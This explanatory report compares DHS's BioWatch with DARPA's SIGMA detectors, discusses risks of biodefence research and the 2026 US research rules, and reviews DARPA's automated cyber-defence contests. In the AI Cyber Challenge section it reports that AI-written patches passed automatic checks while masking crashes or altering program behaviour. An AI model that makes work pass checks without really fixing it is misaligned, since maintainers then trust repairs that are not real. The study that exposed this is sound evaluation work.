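DHS had meanwhile been trying to replace the filters with Generation 3, a "lab-in-a-box" that would automatically collect air, test it and send the result. DHS wanted results in under six hours. If antibiotics were then distributed within 48 hours, as planned, the last person would receive pills within 54 hours of the release, 6 to 30 hours sooner than with the existing system.

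The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported GAO's finding that by early 2008 DHS leaders "had established a course" for buying the technology before anyone had defined its mission. In October 2009 a senior official backed the purchase without much of the data needed for the decision. DHS cancelled Generation 3 in April 2014, after testing difficulties and an analysis from which it concluded that the advantages did not justify the cost. A New York Times article of November 2026, which Mauroni quotes, blamed a lack of funding for the failure to modernise such detectors, but GAO's account suggests that money was only part of the problem.

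The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), was a plan to combine air-monitoring sensors, software that looks for anomalies, and devices for checking samples on the spot, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021). An earlier proposal had used sensors that could not tell dangerous germs from pollen or dust, and DHS hoped machine learning would solve this problem. GAO judged the technologies to be at an early stage and warned that false alarms might continue. DHS later paused BD21 to reassess its needs, as Defense Daily reported in *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

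BioWatch continues largely in its original form. In April 2026, DHS said the program was operating in more than 30 metropolitan areas, still using 24-hour filters. DHS also offered up to $10 million in grants for three months of field work, but the money could not be spent on research.

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which ran BioWatch, no longer exists. The 2026 funding law allowed DHS to dismantle it and divide up its work (Painter 2026, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* gives $83.7 million to a "Biological Support Program" at FEMA, the federal disaster agency. This is probably BioWatch, whose budget was nearly $87 million in 2015. At about $85 million a year, BioWatch would have cost roughly $2 billion since 2003, though actual budgets varied.

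Research on new detectors moved to DHS's Science and Technology Directorate, which now has to persuade FEMA to adopt whatever it develops. Coyle (2026, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*) thinks that moving training to FEMA makes sense, but that replacing an assistant secretary with a coordinator will greatly reduce the influence of this work within the department. In September the directorate opened a prize competition for algorithms that identify biological threats (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). By November it had chosen eight finalists, who won up to $10,000 each from a total of nearly $1 million (Newsroom America), which is small compared with the cost of running the filters.

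### How SIGMA finds a source

SIGMA detects gamma rays and neutrons from radioactive materials. DARPA funded a detector about the size of a smartphone, which sends its readings to a central system over the mobile phone network. The agency brought the price down to around $400 each in orders of 10,000. An order of that size costs about $4 million, less than 5% of BioWatch's annual cost, although a working network also needs software, staff and some larger detectors in vehicles.

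A cheap detector on its own is not very informative, because radiation is everywhere. Granite buildings give it off, rain washes natural radioactivity out of the air, and some patients are briefly radioactive after a scan. Counts also fluctuate at random, typically by about the square root of their average. Suppose a detector normally records 100 counts in a short interval, give or take 10, and a hidden source adds 20. Chance alone would produce a reading of 120 or more in about one of every 44 intervals, so 1,000 detectors set to alarm at that level would produce about 23 false alarms per interval.

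Now suppose the source affects nine detectors equally and a computer adds up their counts. The normal total is 900, give or take 30, and the source adds 180. The signal is nine times larger than with one detector, but the noise is only three times larger. The increase is therefore six times the usual fluctuation, which chance would produce only about once in a billion intervals.

Background radiation also changes from street to street, so the network needs a baseline for each place. People and vehicles carrying detectors build up a map, and the software compares each new reading with past ones from the same spot. It can also check whether a rise moves from one detector to the next, as it would if someone were driving a source through the city. The energy of the gamma rays helps to identify the material. Caesium-137, which a terrorist might put in a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive dust,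 produces gamma rays of a different energy from those of the isotopes that hospitals commonly use for scans.

In October 2016, hundreds of volunteers carried about 1,000 of the devices around the National Mall in Washington for several hours. DARPA gave them a scavenger hunt about a fictional missing scientist to keep them moving. Washington's ambulances also carried larger detectors for several months, which let DARPA map the city's background radiation. The tests showed that a network of this size could run in a real city. They provided less evidence about whether it would find a deliberately hidden source. Highly enriched uranium, one of the two main bomb materials, gives off weak gamma rays that a layer of lead can block.

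The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs the region's main airports and several of its bridges and tunnels, had been testing more than 100 SIGMA sensors since 2016 when it took over the system in 2020. Little has been published since then about the size of its network. DHS also pays for radiation detectors for local police and other responders through a programme called Securing the Cities. The programme moved to FEMA in 2026 with a budget of $34.5 million.

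### Why the results differed

Radioactive sources are easier to detect than spores, mainly because they emit radiation continuously and a detector can measure it from a distance in seconds. A spore gives off no such distinctive signal, so somebody has to collect it and read its DNA, and even then the result may come from a harmless relative. DARPA ran into the same obstacle when it extended SIGMA to chemical, biological and explosive threats from 2018. No biological sensor from that work had replaced BioWatch's filters by April 2026.

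Radiation detectors are also easier to test. Engineers can carry a real source past them and count how often they respond, whereas BioWatch's testers had to rely on test chambers and substitute agents. SIGMA started from a mature technology and had to make the detectors cheaper and network them, while BioWatch's Generation 3 needed a machine that could do a laboratory's work reliably and unattended in places such as subway stations.

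The organization that took over SIGMA had tried the equipment four years earlier, when it could still influence the design. For BioWatch Generation 3, DHS chose the technology before deciding what it was for, and local health officials would have had to act on the system's alarms. Mauroni adds that DHS could not evaluate improved detectors from industry.

However, BioWatch has moved from research into use far more successfully than SIGMA. It reached cities within months and still covers more than 30 of them, while SIGMA's best-documented permanent deployment is in a single region. BioWatch shows that a government can field a defence widely without knowing whether it works, and then find it hard to stop. According to Mauroni, nobody wanted to take the blame for shutting down a flawed system that might one day detect an attack.

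### Deterrence, reassurance and lives saved

Neither system is publicly known to have caught an attacker. American cities have had no large germ or dirty-bomb attacks since 2003, but they had none before then either, so the absence of attacks is weak evidence that the sensors have had an effect.

Defenders argue that sensors can deter attacks. DHS says it wants BioWatch to "decrease the likelihood of future aerosolized biological incidents and attacks", mainly by making local officials better prepared. A terrorist who expects prompt treatment to save most of the victims has less reason to attack, and keeping the collectors' locations secret makes an attack harder to plan. But the terrorist could choose another city, a germ that BioWatch doesn't test for, or a different method. Outdoor collectors would probably have missed the anthrax letters of 2001. The case for deterrence is stronger for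 SIGMA, because police could seize radioactive material before anyone used it, whereas BioWatch can only detect a germ after its release.

When a suspicious powder or an unusual illness appears, clean BioWatch filters give officials some evidence against a wider attack, although they could give false comfort if the system is less sensitive than officials believe. BioWatch's local committees have had a more practical benefit. A supporter of the former DHS office wrote in The Hill that Seattle's committee was the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and credited the group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States. This benefit came from the relationships, which a city could maintain without filters.

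The argument for BioWatch as insurance is better. DHS cites a 1997 economic model in which a biological attack costs between $478 million and $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed, so even a small reduction in harm could pay for many years of filters. At the invented rate of 0.018 true alarms a year, if each attack would kill 10,000 people and a warning would save a tenth of them, BioWatch would save an average of 18 lives a year at about $4.7 million each. American agencies often value a prevented death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the system would be worth its cost. However, BioWatch would save no lives if patients arriving at hospitals would reveal the attack just as soon.

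## When defensive biology adds risk

The anthrax letters of 2001 led the American government to create BioWatch and Project BioShield. The FBI later concluded that the letters had come from inside the country's own biodefence programme. Biodefence research can endanger people if a staff member misuses germs, an accident releases them, or an attacker copies the methods. A foreign government may also mistake the research for a weapons programme and start one of its own.

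### The anthrax letters

Between 4 October and 20 November 2001, 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The FBI's main suspect was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Prosecutors suggested he had feared for the future of his vaccine research and wanted to revive interest in it. Ivins maintained his innocence. He died by suicide in 2008 as the FBI began to focus on him, so no court tested the evidence.

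The FBI had matched the anthrax to a flask that Ivins controlled. A committee of scientists reviewed this work and agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which many defence laboratories used. But the committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011) reported that the committee thought the FBI had overstated the link to the flask. The Justice Department replied that the new forensic science had still been significant in solving the case, and the FBI maintained that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation.

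These doubts are mainly about Ivins. The Ames strain is rare in nature, so the spores probably descended from a laboratory's research stock, whoever posted them. The number of people with access to such stocks therefore matters, and it grew after 2001 because the government spent much more on biodefence. If each person with access had a one in 100,000 chance per year of misusing a germ, the chance of at least one misuse over ten years would be about 5% with 500 people and about 63% with 10,000. The rate is invented, and better vetting could lower it. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, vetting new staff would not have stopped him, because he had worked at Fort Detrick for about two decades when the letters were sent.

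### DARPA refuses DEFUSE

In 2018 DARPA was looking for ways to stop animal viruses from spreading to people, through its PREEMPT programme (Preventing Emerging Pathogenic Threats). EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation led by Peter Daszak, asked DARPA for $14.2 million for a project called DEFUSE. Its partners included the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. They wanted to study bat coronaviruses, alter some of them in the laboratory, and reduce how much virus bats shed in their caves.

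DARPA turned the proposal down. The Washington Examiner's *Daszak’s coronavirus grant was rejected by Pentagon over ‘gain of function’ concerns* reported that the agency was worried about danger to local communities and about gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The reviewers still rated the proposal "selectable", and two of the three were interested in its aim of preventing infections from bats, but the applicants had not included a plan for managing dual-use risks. DARPA was willing to consider funding parts of the project if money became available and the contract included such a plan and rules for communicating the results.

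The screening worked in that DARPA's reviewers noticed a danger the applicants had not dealt with. But the refusal only withheld DARPA's own money, and DARPA could not stop another funder from paying for the same experiments. Daszak had already presented the idea to officials from numerous federal agencies at a meeting that January, according to a letter to DARPA from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024).

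Daszak has said the work was never done because DARPA did not fund it. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, in *American scientists misled Pentagon on research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology*, questions whether some of the work went ahead with other money. DARPA's refusal does not settle how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Some people believe scientists engineered the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

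### Insect Allies and the treaty on biological weapons

DARPA's Insect Allies programme aimed to alter crops using viruses carried by insects. DARPA (2016) justified it by saying that existing genetic methods generally could not change mature plants. Guy Reeves, one of the programme's critics in *Science* in 2018, said that it was "very much easier" to kill or sterilise a plant by gene editing than to make it resistant to insects or weedkiller, according to the Max Planck Society's *A step towards biological warfare with insects?*.

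If Reeves is right, the programme could have created a danger even if it failed as a defence. A weapon would need fewer biological interactions to go right than a defence would. Fred Gould, an entomologist who was not involved, thought the chance of the defence working was "pretty close to zero", because too many interactions would have to go exactly as planned.

The critics also warned that other governments could see Insect Allies as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which more than 180 states have joined. The treaty bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification, and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. It has no list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a small stock of anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but not to make a weapon.

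Judging purpose is difficult because the treaty has no inspectors. Negotiations over an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Governments are supposed to declare their biodefence work every year, but many do not, and nobody routinely checks the declarations. Outsiders have to judge intent from what they can see:

- whether the project suits its stated purpose, or a simpler method would do as well
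- whether the types and amounts of germs are reasonable for that purpose
- who pays for the work and who will use the result
- how much the government publishes

Insect Allies looked suspicious on the first and third points. The critics asked why anyone would use insects when farmers can spray their crops, and the money came from the military. But DARPA had announced the programme publicly and was funding university scientists. The programme manager, Blake Bextine, said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Pentagon bugs study stirs bioweapon fears* that the work was solely for peaceful purposes and that agencies responsible for agricultural safety had reviewed it. He acknowledged that it could be dual-use, but said this was true of almost any advanced technology.

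A plant scientist named Stack defended the programme by arguing that there are "many easier ways to cause harm". The lawyer Silja Voeneky, one of the critics, replied that this argument is not relevant to the Convention, according to MR Online. She is right about the law, because inefficiency does not make a weapon legal. Stack's point still matters for estimating the risk, since a terrorist would probably choose something simpler. The evidence does not show that DARPA wanted a weapon. The critics' concern about how the programme would look to other countries is harder to dismiss, because a rival that wrongly suspected a weapons programme could start its own.

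### Why secrecy looks like guilt

The War Zone's *DARPA’s Virus-Carrying Bugs Aren’t Officially Weapons* noted that Russia was then accusing the United States, without evidence, of running a secret biological weapons programme from a laboratory in Georgia. Public information can help other countries judge false accusations, though it cannot stop a government from making them.

Suppose a foreign analyst believes that one in ten military biology projects is offensive, and that governments hide 95% of offensive projects and 30% of defensive ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 95 offensive and 270 defensive ones would be secret. A secret project would then have a 26% chance of being offensive, against less than 1% for an open one (5 out of 635). These numbers are invented, but secrecy makes a project more likely to be offensive whenever governments hide a larger share of their offensive work than of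 their defensive work. Work that appears open can still be offensive, as when the Soviet Union ran much of its illegal programme through an organisation that officially made civilian medicines.

American secrecy caused this kind of suspicion in 2001, when newspapers revealed that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it worked. Officials called the project defensive, and the copies contained no live germs. But the Biological Weapons Convention also covers delivery equipment, and other countries could not tell why the CIA had built the copies.

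Publishing everything about a defensive biology project would reassure foreign governments but also help attackers. A government can reduce this conflict by disclosing the project's purpose, budget and safety reviews while withholding the most dangerous details. Outsiders will still have to trust the government about whatever it withholds.

### Safe Genes and the case for building brakes

DARPA announced Safe Genes in 2016, the same year as Insect Allies. Safe Genes was meant to control gene drives, which scientists were already developing elsewhere. A gene drive passes an edited trait to almost all of an organism's offspring, instead of the usual half. In the simplest model, a perfect drive that starts in 1% of the copies of a gene in a population reaches more than 99% in nine generations. A gene drive might wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria, but it could also be hard to stop after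 an accidental or hostile release.

DARPA wanted to find controls that would help responsible scientists and protect against irresponsible ones (DARPA, 2016). In 2017 it chose seven teams and planned to spend $65 million over four years (DARPA, 2017). In Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok*, programme manager Renee Wegrzyn compared the work to fitting a car with brakes and seat belts before it leaves the garage. The article also described a National Academies report predicting that traditional containment would fall short for systems designed to spread genes.

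Little other work of this kind existed. Kevin Esvelt, a gene-drive researcher, had co-authored a paper on safety guidelines that also showed how to reverse a drive in yeast. In Xconomy's *With New Program, DARPA To Encourage Safety “Brakes” For Gene Editing*, Wegrzyn called that the only such effort, and Esvelt praised DARPA for putting "safety first". The programme therefore probably paid for research that would otherwise have come later.

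By 2019, DARPA-funded teams were studying gene drives with mathematical models, in cages and in secure enclosures that imitated natural environments (DARPA, 2019). They were also investigating how a population could become resistant to a drive and stop it from spreading. The clearest result was a set of inhibitors, substances that switch gene editors off. DARPA built on these with a new programme, B-SAFE, which aims to find inhibitors that work against many kinds of editor (DARPA, 2024).

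An inhibitor is a good defensive product because an attacker gains little from having it. The rest of the Safe Genes programme was less clearly defensive. Teams had to work with gene drives to learn how to stop them, and DARPA became one of the field's largest funders, which alarmed campaigners against military involvement. One proposed remedy, a "reversal drive" that restores the original gene, is itself a gene drive that somebody would have to release. Safe Genes made progress on ways to stop gene drives, but laboratory tests cannot show how well those methods would work in the wild.

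### Four questions for programme managers

Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, wanted his staff to think about such dangers before a programme began. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he described the questions that IARPA put to its programme managers. In paraphrase:

1. If the technology might not stay secret forever, would you regret having invented it?
2. Does it have built-in safeguards, so that nobody could use it against the United States after a leak?
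3. Does it give the United States an advantage over others?
4. Could somebody misuse it in a way that would be catastrophic in itself?

The first question is the most useful because it assumes that security will eventually fail, so a manager cannot answer it by promising better security. A gene-editing inhibitor would pass easily, because it would still help defenders if everyone knew how to make it. Insect Allies would have done less well on the second question, because anyone copying the method could leave out DARPA's safeguards.

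The third question protects a country's interests, but not necessarily the world's. A technology could give the United States a large advantage and still make a catastrophe more likely, for example by pushing a rival to rush its own work. Matheny also didn't say how bad an answer would have to be to stop a programme, and the answers came from people who wanted their programmes to go ahead.

IARPA separately weighed the advantages and disadvantages of secrecy for each programme, Matheny explained in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. This included working out where to find the researchers who could solve the problem. Many good scientists have no security clearance, so secrecy can weaken a defensive programme as well as make it look offensive.

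### Putting numbers on misuse

In June 2023 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a way for DARPA to judge risk more precisely in *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk*. The agency would first ask a wide range of people what could go wrong with a proposed programme. Forecasters would then estimate how likely an adversary is to misuse, steal or copy the technology within a given period, and how much harm this would do. Security experts would check the estimates and the reasoning.

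The forecasters could be a dedicated team, DARPA's existing Tech Council or the programme managers themselves. Managers know the technology best, but the institute warns that they may face pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion. A small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. Suppose a programme would save an expected 1,000 lives, and misuse would kill a million people. If the manager puts the chance of misuse at 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is 200 lives and the programme looks worthwhile. But if the true chance is 1 in 500, the expected loss is 2,000 lives and DARPA should not go ahead.

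The mistake would probably not show up in the manager's record. Even if DARPA ran 100 such programmes, each with a true risk of 1 in 500, the chance that nobody misused any of them would be 82%. With a true risk of 1 in 5,000, it would be 98%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the managers estimated the risks correctly.

The institute proposes concentrating on forecasts that can be checked while the forecasters are still in their jobs, such as whether another laboratory will copy a method within two years. DARPA could then give more weight to estimates of the larger, slower risks from people with good records. This is sensible, but someone good at predicting which laboratory will copy a method may be no better than others at judging whether a terrorist will use it. An independent team would reduce the conflict of interest but would not solve that problem. Writing the estimates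 down would still help, because a later reviewer could see which assumption had justified the programme.

### American rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and prepare a new policy within months. By September they had missed the deadline (Reason, 2025). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026 and replaced the 2024 rules.

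The older approach relied heavily on lists of germs. The new one looks at what an experiment could do. It bans federal money for research that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a germ more harmful, helping it to spread or evade vaccines, or recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers the creation of "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Research that only might produce one of these results can still get money after review:

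1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal could fall under the policy and signs a statement.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work out of the banned category.
3. A single national review body examines the plan and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides. If it pays for the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

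Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that the policy does not apply to them. These audits are a useful check on the first step, which otherwise depends on scientists judging the danger of their own work.

Researchers could no longer take a proposal like DEFUSE from one federal agency to another in search of an easier reviewer, and the policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern". The national review body would probably have examined Insect Allies too, because the definition includes harm to plants. A gene drive in mosquitoes may fall outside the policy, which covers microbes and infectious material. The National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes separate safety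 rules for all biohazards, with supporting guidance on gene drives, and was open for comments until October. Reviewing research proposals would do little to stop an employee from stealing from an approved stock. Protection against such theft depends mainly on the older security rules for dangerous germs, which remain in force.

Military research can be reviewed faster. After consulting the White House, an agency head can request that work "critical to national security" be reviewed within 30 days. The review body's annual reports will leave out information that might compromise national security, so other countries will learn least about the projects they are most likely to suspect.

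Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict or too weak. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks it could be either, depending on how officials apply it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that a broad ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

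The suspensions of 2025 give some support to the fear of overreach. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that they stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research also stopped. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that paused work must wait until agencies finish their guidance. The policy required the national review body to exist by 18 October and agencies to issue guidance to institutions by 17 November, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027. By early December the government had apparently announced neither the body nor the guidance.

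Federal funding rules also do not cover people who take no federal money. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check every customer and screen orders for dangerous sequences. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that skip these checks. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap, and the organisation wants lawmakers to combine them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

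## Finding and repairing software flaws: DARPA's cyber programmes

Tools that find software flaws are dual-use, like much research in biology, but defenders have one advantage because attackers can't exploit a flaw on computers where it has been fixed. Unprotected computers can fail quickly. According to *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025), NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk and destroyed 50,000 of its computers in seven minutes.

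DARPA has tried to repair software flaws automatically and to build software without them. It had demonstrated both approaches by early 2017, but neither spread quickly.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years, until spring 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers. Experts were finding such flaws by hand, and DARPA wanted machines that could find and fix them before attackers found them (DARPA, 2016).

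More than 100 groups registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each team's computer received the same programs, which contained planted flaws, and had to repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies without human help. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, explains that a patch lost points if it broke a program or slowed it down. His company's system, Mayhem, might therefore keep using a flawed program if the patch would slow it by more than 5%. DARPA also gave every team its rivals' patches, so the machines could copy them or look for ways around them.

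Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. It found the rest by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would lead to a particular part of the code. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize even though, as TechBeacon reported, it crashed and did nothing for much of the last part of the contest. It then entered a tournament for human hackers and finished last of 15, but was ahead of some teams for two of the three days.

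The contest showed that a machine could find and patch flaws in unfamiliar software within hours, and sometimes much faster. But the software had been written for the contest, to run on a simplified operating system that nobody used outside it. DARPA published the code the machines produced, and Brumley's company kept developing Mayhem. DARPA did not start a similar contest with real software until 2023. Tyler Nighswander, from the winning team of 2016, competed in the new contest for the company Theori, and the hacking group Shellphish, third in 2016, entered again.

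### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2016 and used formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software or hardware meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only some.

DARPA's *HACMS* describes how researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter that hackers could take over remotely. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its main computer into sealed compartments, after which the hackers could no longer get in. The team then turned to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The hackers soon took control of its flight computer, though Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was secure.

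After the researchers rebuilt the helicopter's software in the same way, the hackers spent six weeks attacking it without success. DARPA then gave them control of the compartment that ran the camera, but they could not break out of it. They failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports a February 2017 flight of the protected helicopter from a Boeing site in Arizona.

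DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's compartment. That guarantee depends on the specification being correct and the assumptions about the hardware being true. The proof showed that a break-in could not spread from the camera software to the flight controls, but it did not make the camera software itself safe. For a large system, containing a break-in is a more realistic goal than proving every line correct.

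DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving trucks, but adoption has been slow. In February 2025, eight years after the flight, DARPA officials were still urging military managers to use tools that Albon described as "idling". Kathleen Fisher, who ran DARPA's information office, blamed "learned helplessness", a belief that flaws are inevitable and that the Pentagon can only pay to repair the damage afterwards. That year Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that it had combined seL4, a verified core program of the kind used in the helicopter, with software for coordinating several drones. The test took place in a simulation, as part of a later DARPA programme. (ARIA, the British agency, wants to apply formal verification to AI.)

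### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA returned to automatic repair with the AI Cyber Challenge. This time the targets were real open-source programs, whose code anybody can read, copy and change. Banks, hospitals and power companies depend on such programs, although volunteers maintain many of them. The teams could also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

ARPA-H, the health research agency, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the results into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. A semifinal that August cut the field from 42 teams to seven. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 of access to its AI models, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing.

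The final, in the summer of 2025, consisted of 53 challenges and ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. The organisers planted new flaws in copies of well-known programs, so that no language model could have seen them in its training data. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest, explain how the scoring favoured work that would help a program's maintainers:

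- An input that proved a flaw existed earned up to 2 points.
- A working patch earned up to 6 points.
- A correct judgement on whether somebody else's report of a flaw was valid earned up to 1 point.
- Correctly linking the proof, patch and report for the same flaw earned up to 7 points, but a wrong link cost as many points as a correct one would have earned.

The first three awards fell steadily to half their value by the deadline. The organisers also penalised inaccuracy by multiplying a team's score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 20% of the time lost 41%. This left teams free to experiment but discouraged them from submitting large numbers of guesses.

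The prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Fisher explained in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that every team had to release its system as open source to get its money. Four teams did so on the day DARPA announced the winners, and the other three did soon afterwards. Trail of Bits, the New York company that came second, also released a version that runs on a laptop.

### How the systems worked

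The teams called their entries cyber reasoning systems. The designs varied a great deal, but a typical one worked in four steps:

1. **Find.** The system fuzzes the program while language models read the code for likely mistakes. The models also write short scripts that produce test inputs. This helps when a flaw appears only in, say, a valid PDF file with unusual contents, which random changes would almost never produce.
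2. **Prove.** The system looks for an input that reliably triggers the flaw, usually by making the program crash. This weeds out false alarms.
3. **Patch.** A language model works out the cause, reads the related code and writes a fix.
4. **Test.** The system rebuilds the program, checks that the input no longer triggers the flaw and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

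The organisers then tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering a flaw would fail if another team had found a different way. In the semifinal, by contrast, a team could submit patches only for flaws it had proved itself, which penalised systems that were good at repairs but poor at discovery.

### What separated the teams

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the deciding factors were whether a system kept running and how often its submissions were correct. The table combines their explanations with the scoreboard from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a presentation by Carney, DARPA's programme manager.

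| Team | Score | Correct submissions | What cost it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | Failed on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | Stopped after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | Stopped after the fourth phase; lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | Lost 13.5 points for inaccuracy |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | Complex system of 53 components that missed some easy flaws |
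| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | A fault in the software that submitted its patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | Crashed after running out of computing resources |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, built much of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs, behind Team Atlanta, but almost none for patches.

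The researchers also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws under ideal conditions. It found 34 of the 63, including three-quarters of those in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. They estimated that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. However, the competitors found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which the researchers credited mainly to language models' ability to understand code.

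Taesoo Kim, who co-wrote the study, led Team Atlanta, and other co-authors worked for a company that helped to run the contest. They had excellent access but also an interest in the contest's reputation. The study's emphasis on reliability favours Team Atlanta, the winner, but the record of when each system stopped supports that emphasis.

The study's most worrying finding was that some patches passed every automatic check but failed human review. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, a proof of each planted flaw and asked for a repair. Its patches for 53 of the flaws passed the checks, but reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of turns. Others changed what the program did; one patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.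 The contest systems made such mistakes too, although the better ones made fewer.

### Reading the results

The published success rates differ because DARPA first said that it had planted 70 flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The number of flaws found and patched did not change:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first count | Final, corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
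| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) says the teams patched 68% of the "vulnerabilities identified", but that figure is the share of all planted flaws. The teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 80% of those. The results were much better than in the semifinal, partly because the restrictions on the teams' computing were looser and the rules for patches had changed.

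The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. Using the contest's database, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. At least ten of the 25 made a program run out of memory or a similar resource. Attackers could use these to crash a program, but flaws that let them take control are more dangerous.

Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, not including the time a maintainer would need to review it. DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per task. Carney's presentation defines a task as a successful proof, patch, report assessment or link between them, so repairing one flaw could involve several tasks. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models and patched 54 flaws, 43 planted and 11 real, which comes to about $6,600 per repaired flaw. This figure is too high for a single system,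 because all seven were working on the same flaws, but it is a better guide than $152 to what the contest's repairs cost.

### From the contest to real software

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for the finalists to use their systems on important software, up to $200,000 per team. By the time this work ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database software SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw, leaving about 40% of the money unclaimed.

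For this work, the teams had to adapt their systems to produce clear reports for maintainers rather than raw data for a contest scoreboard. Trail of Bits also built a new system to examine medical devices, because many run on compiled code, which is much harder for language models to interpret than the source code used in the contest. Its work for the US health department, with hospitals and their suppliers, has led to many repairs and is the best example so far of the programme reaching critical infrastructure.

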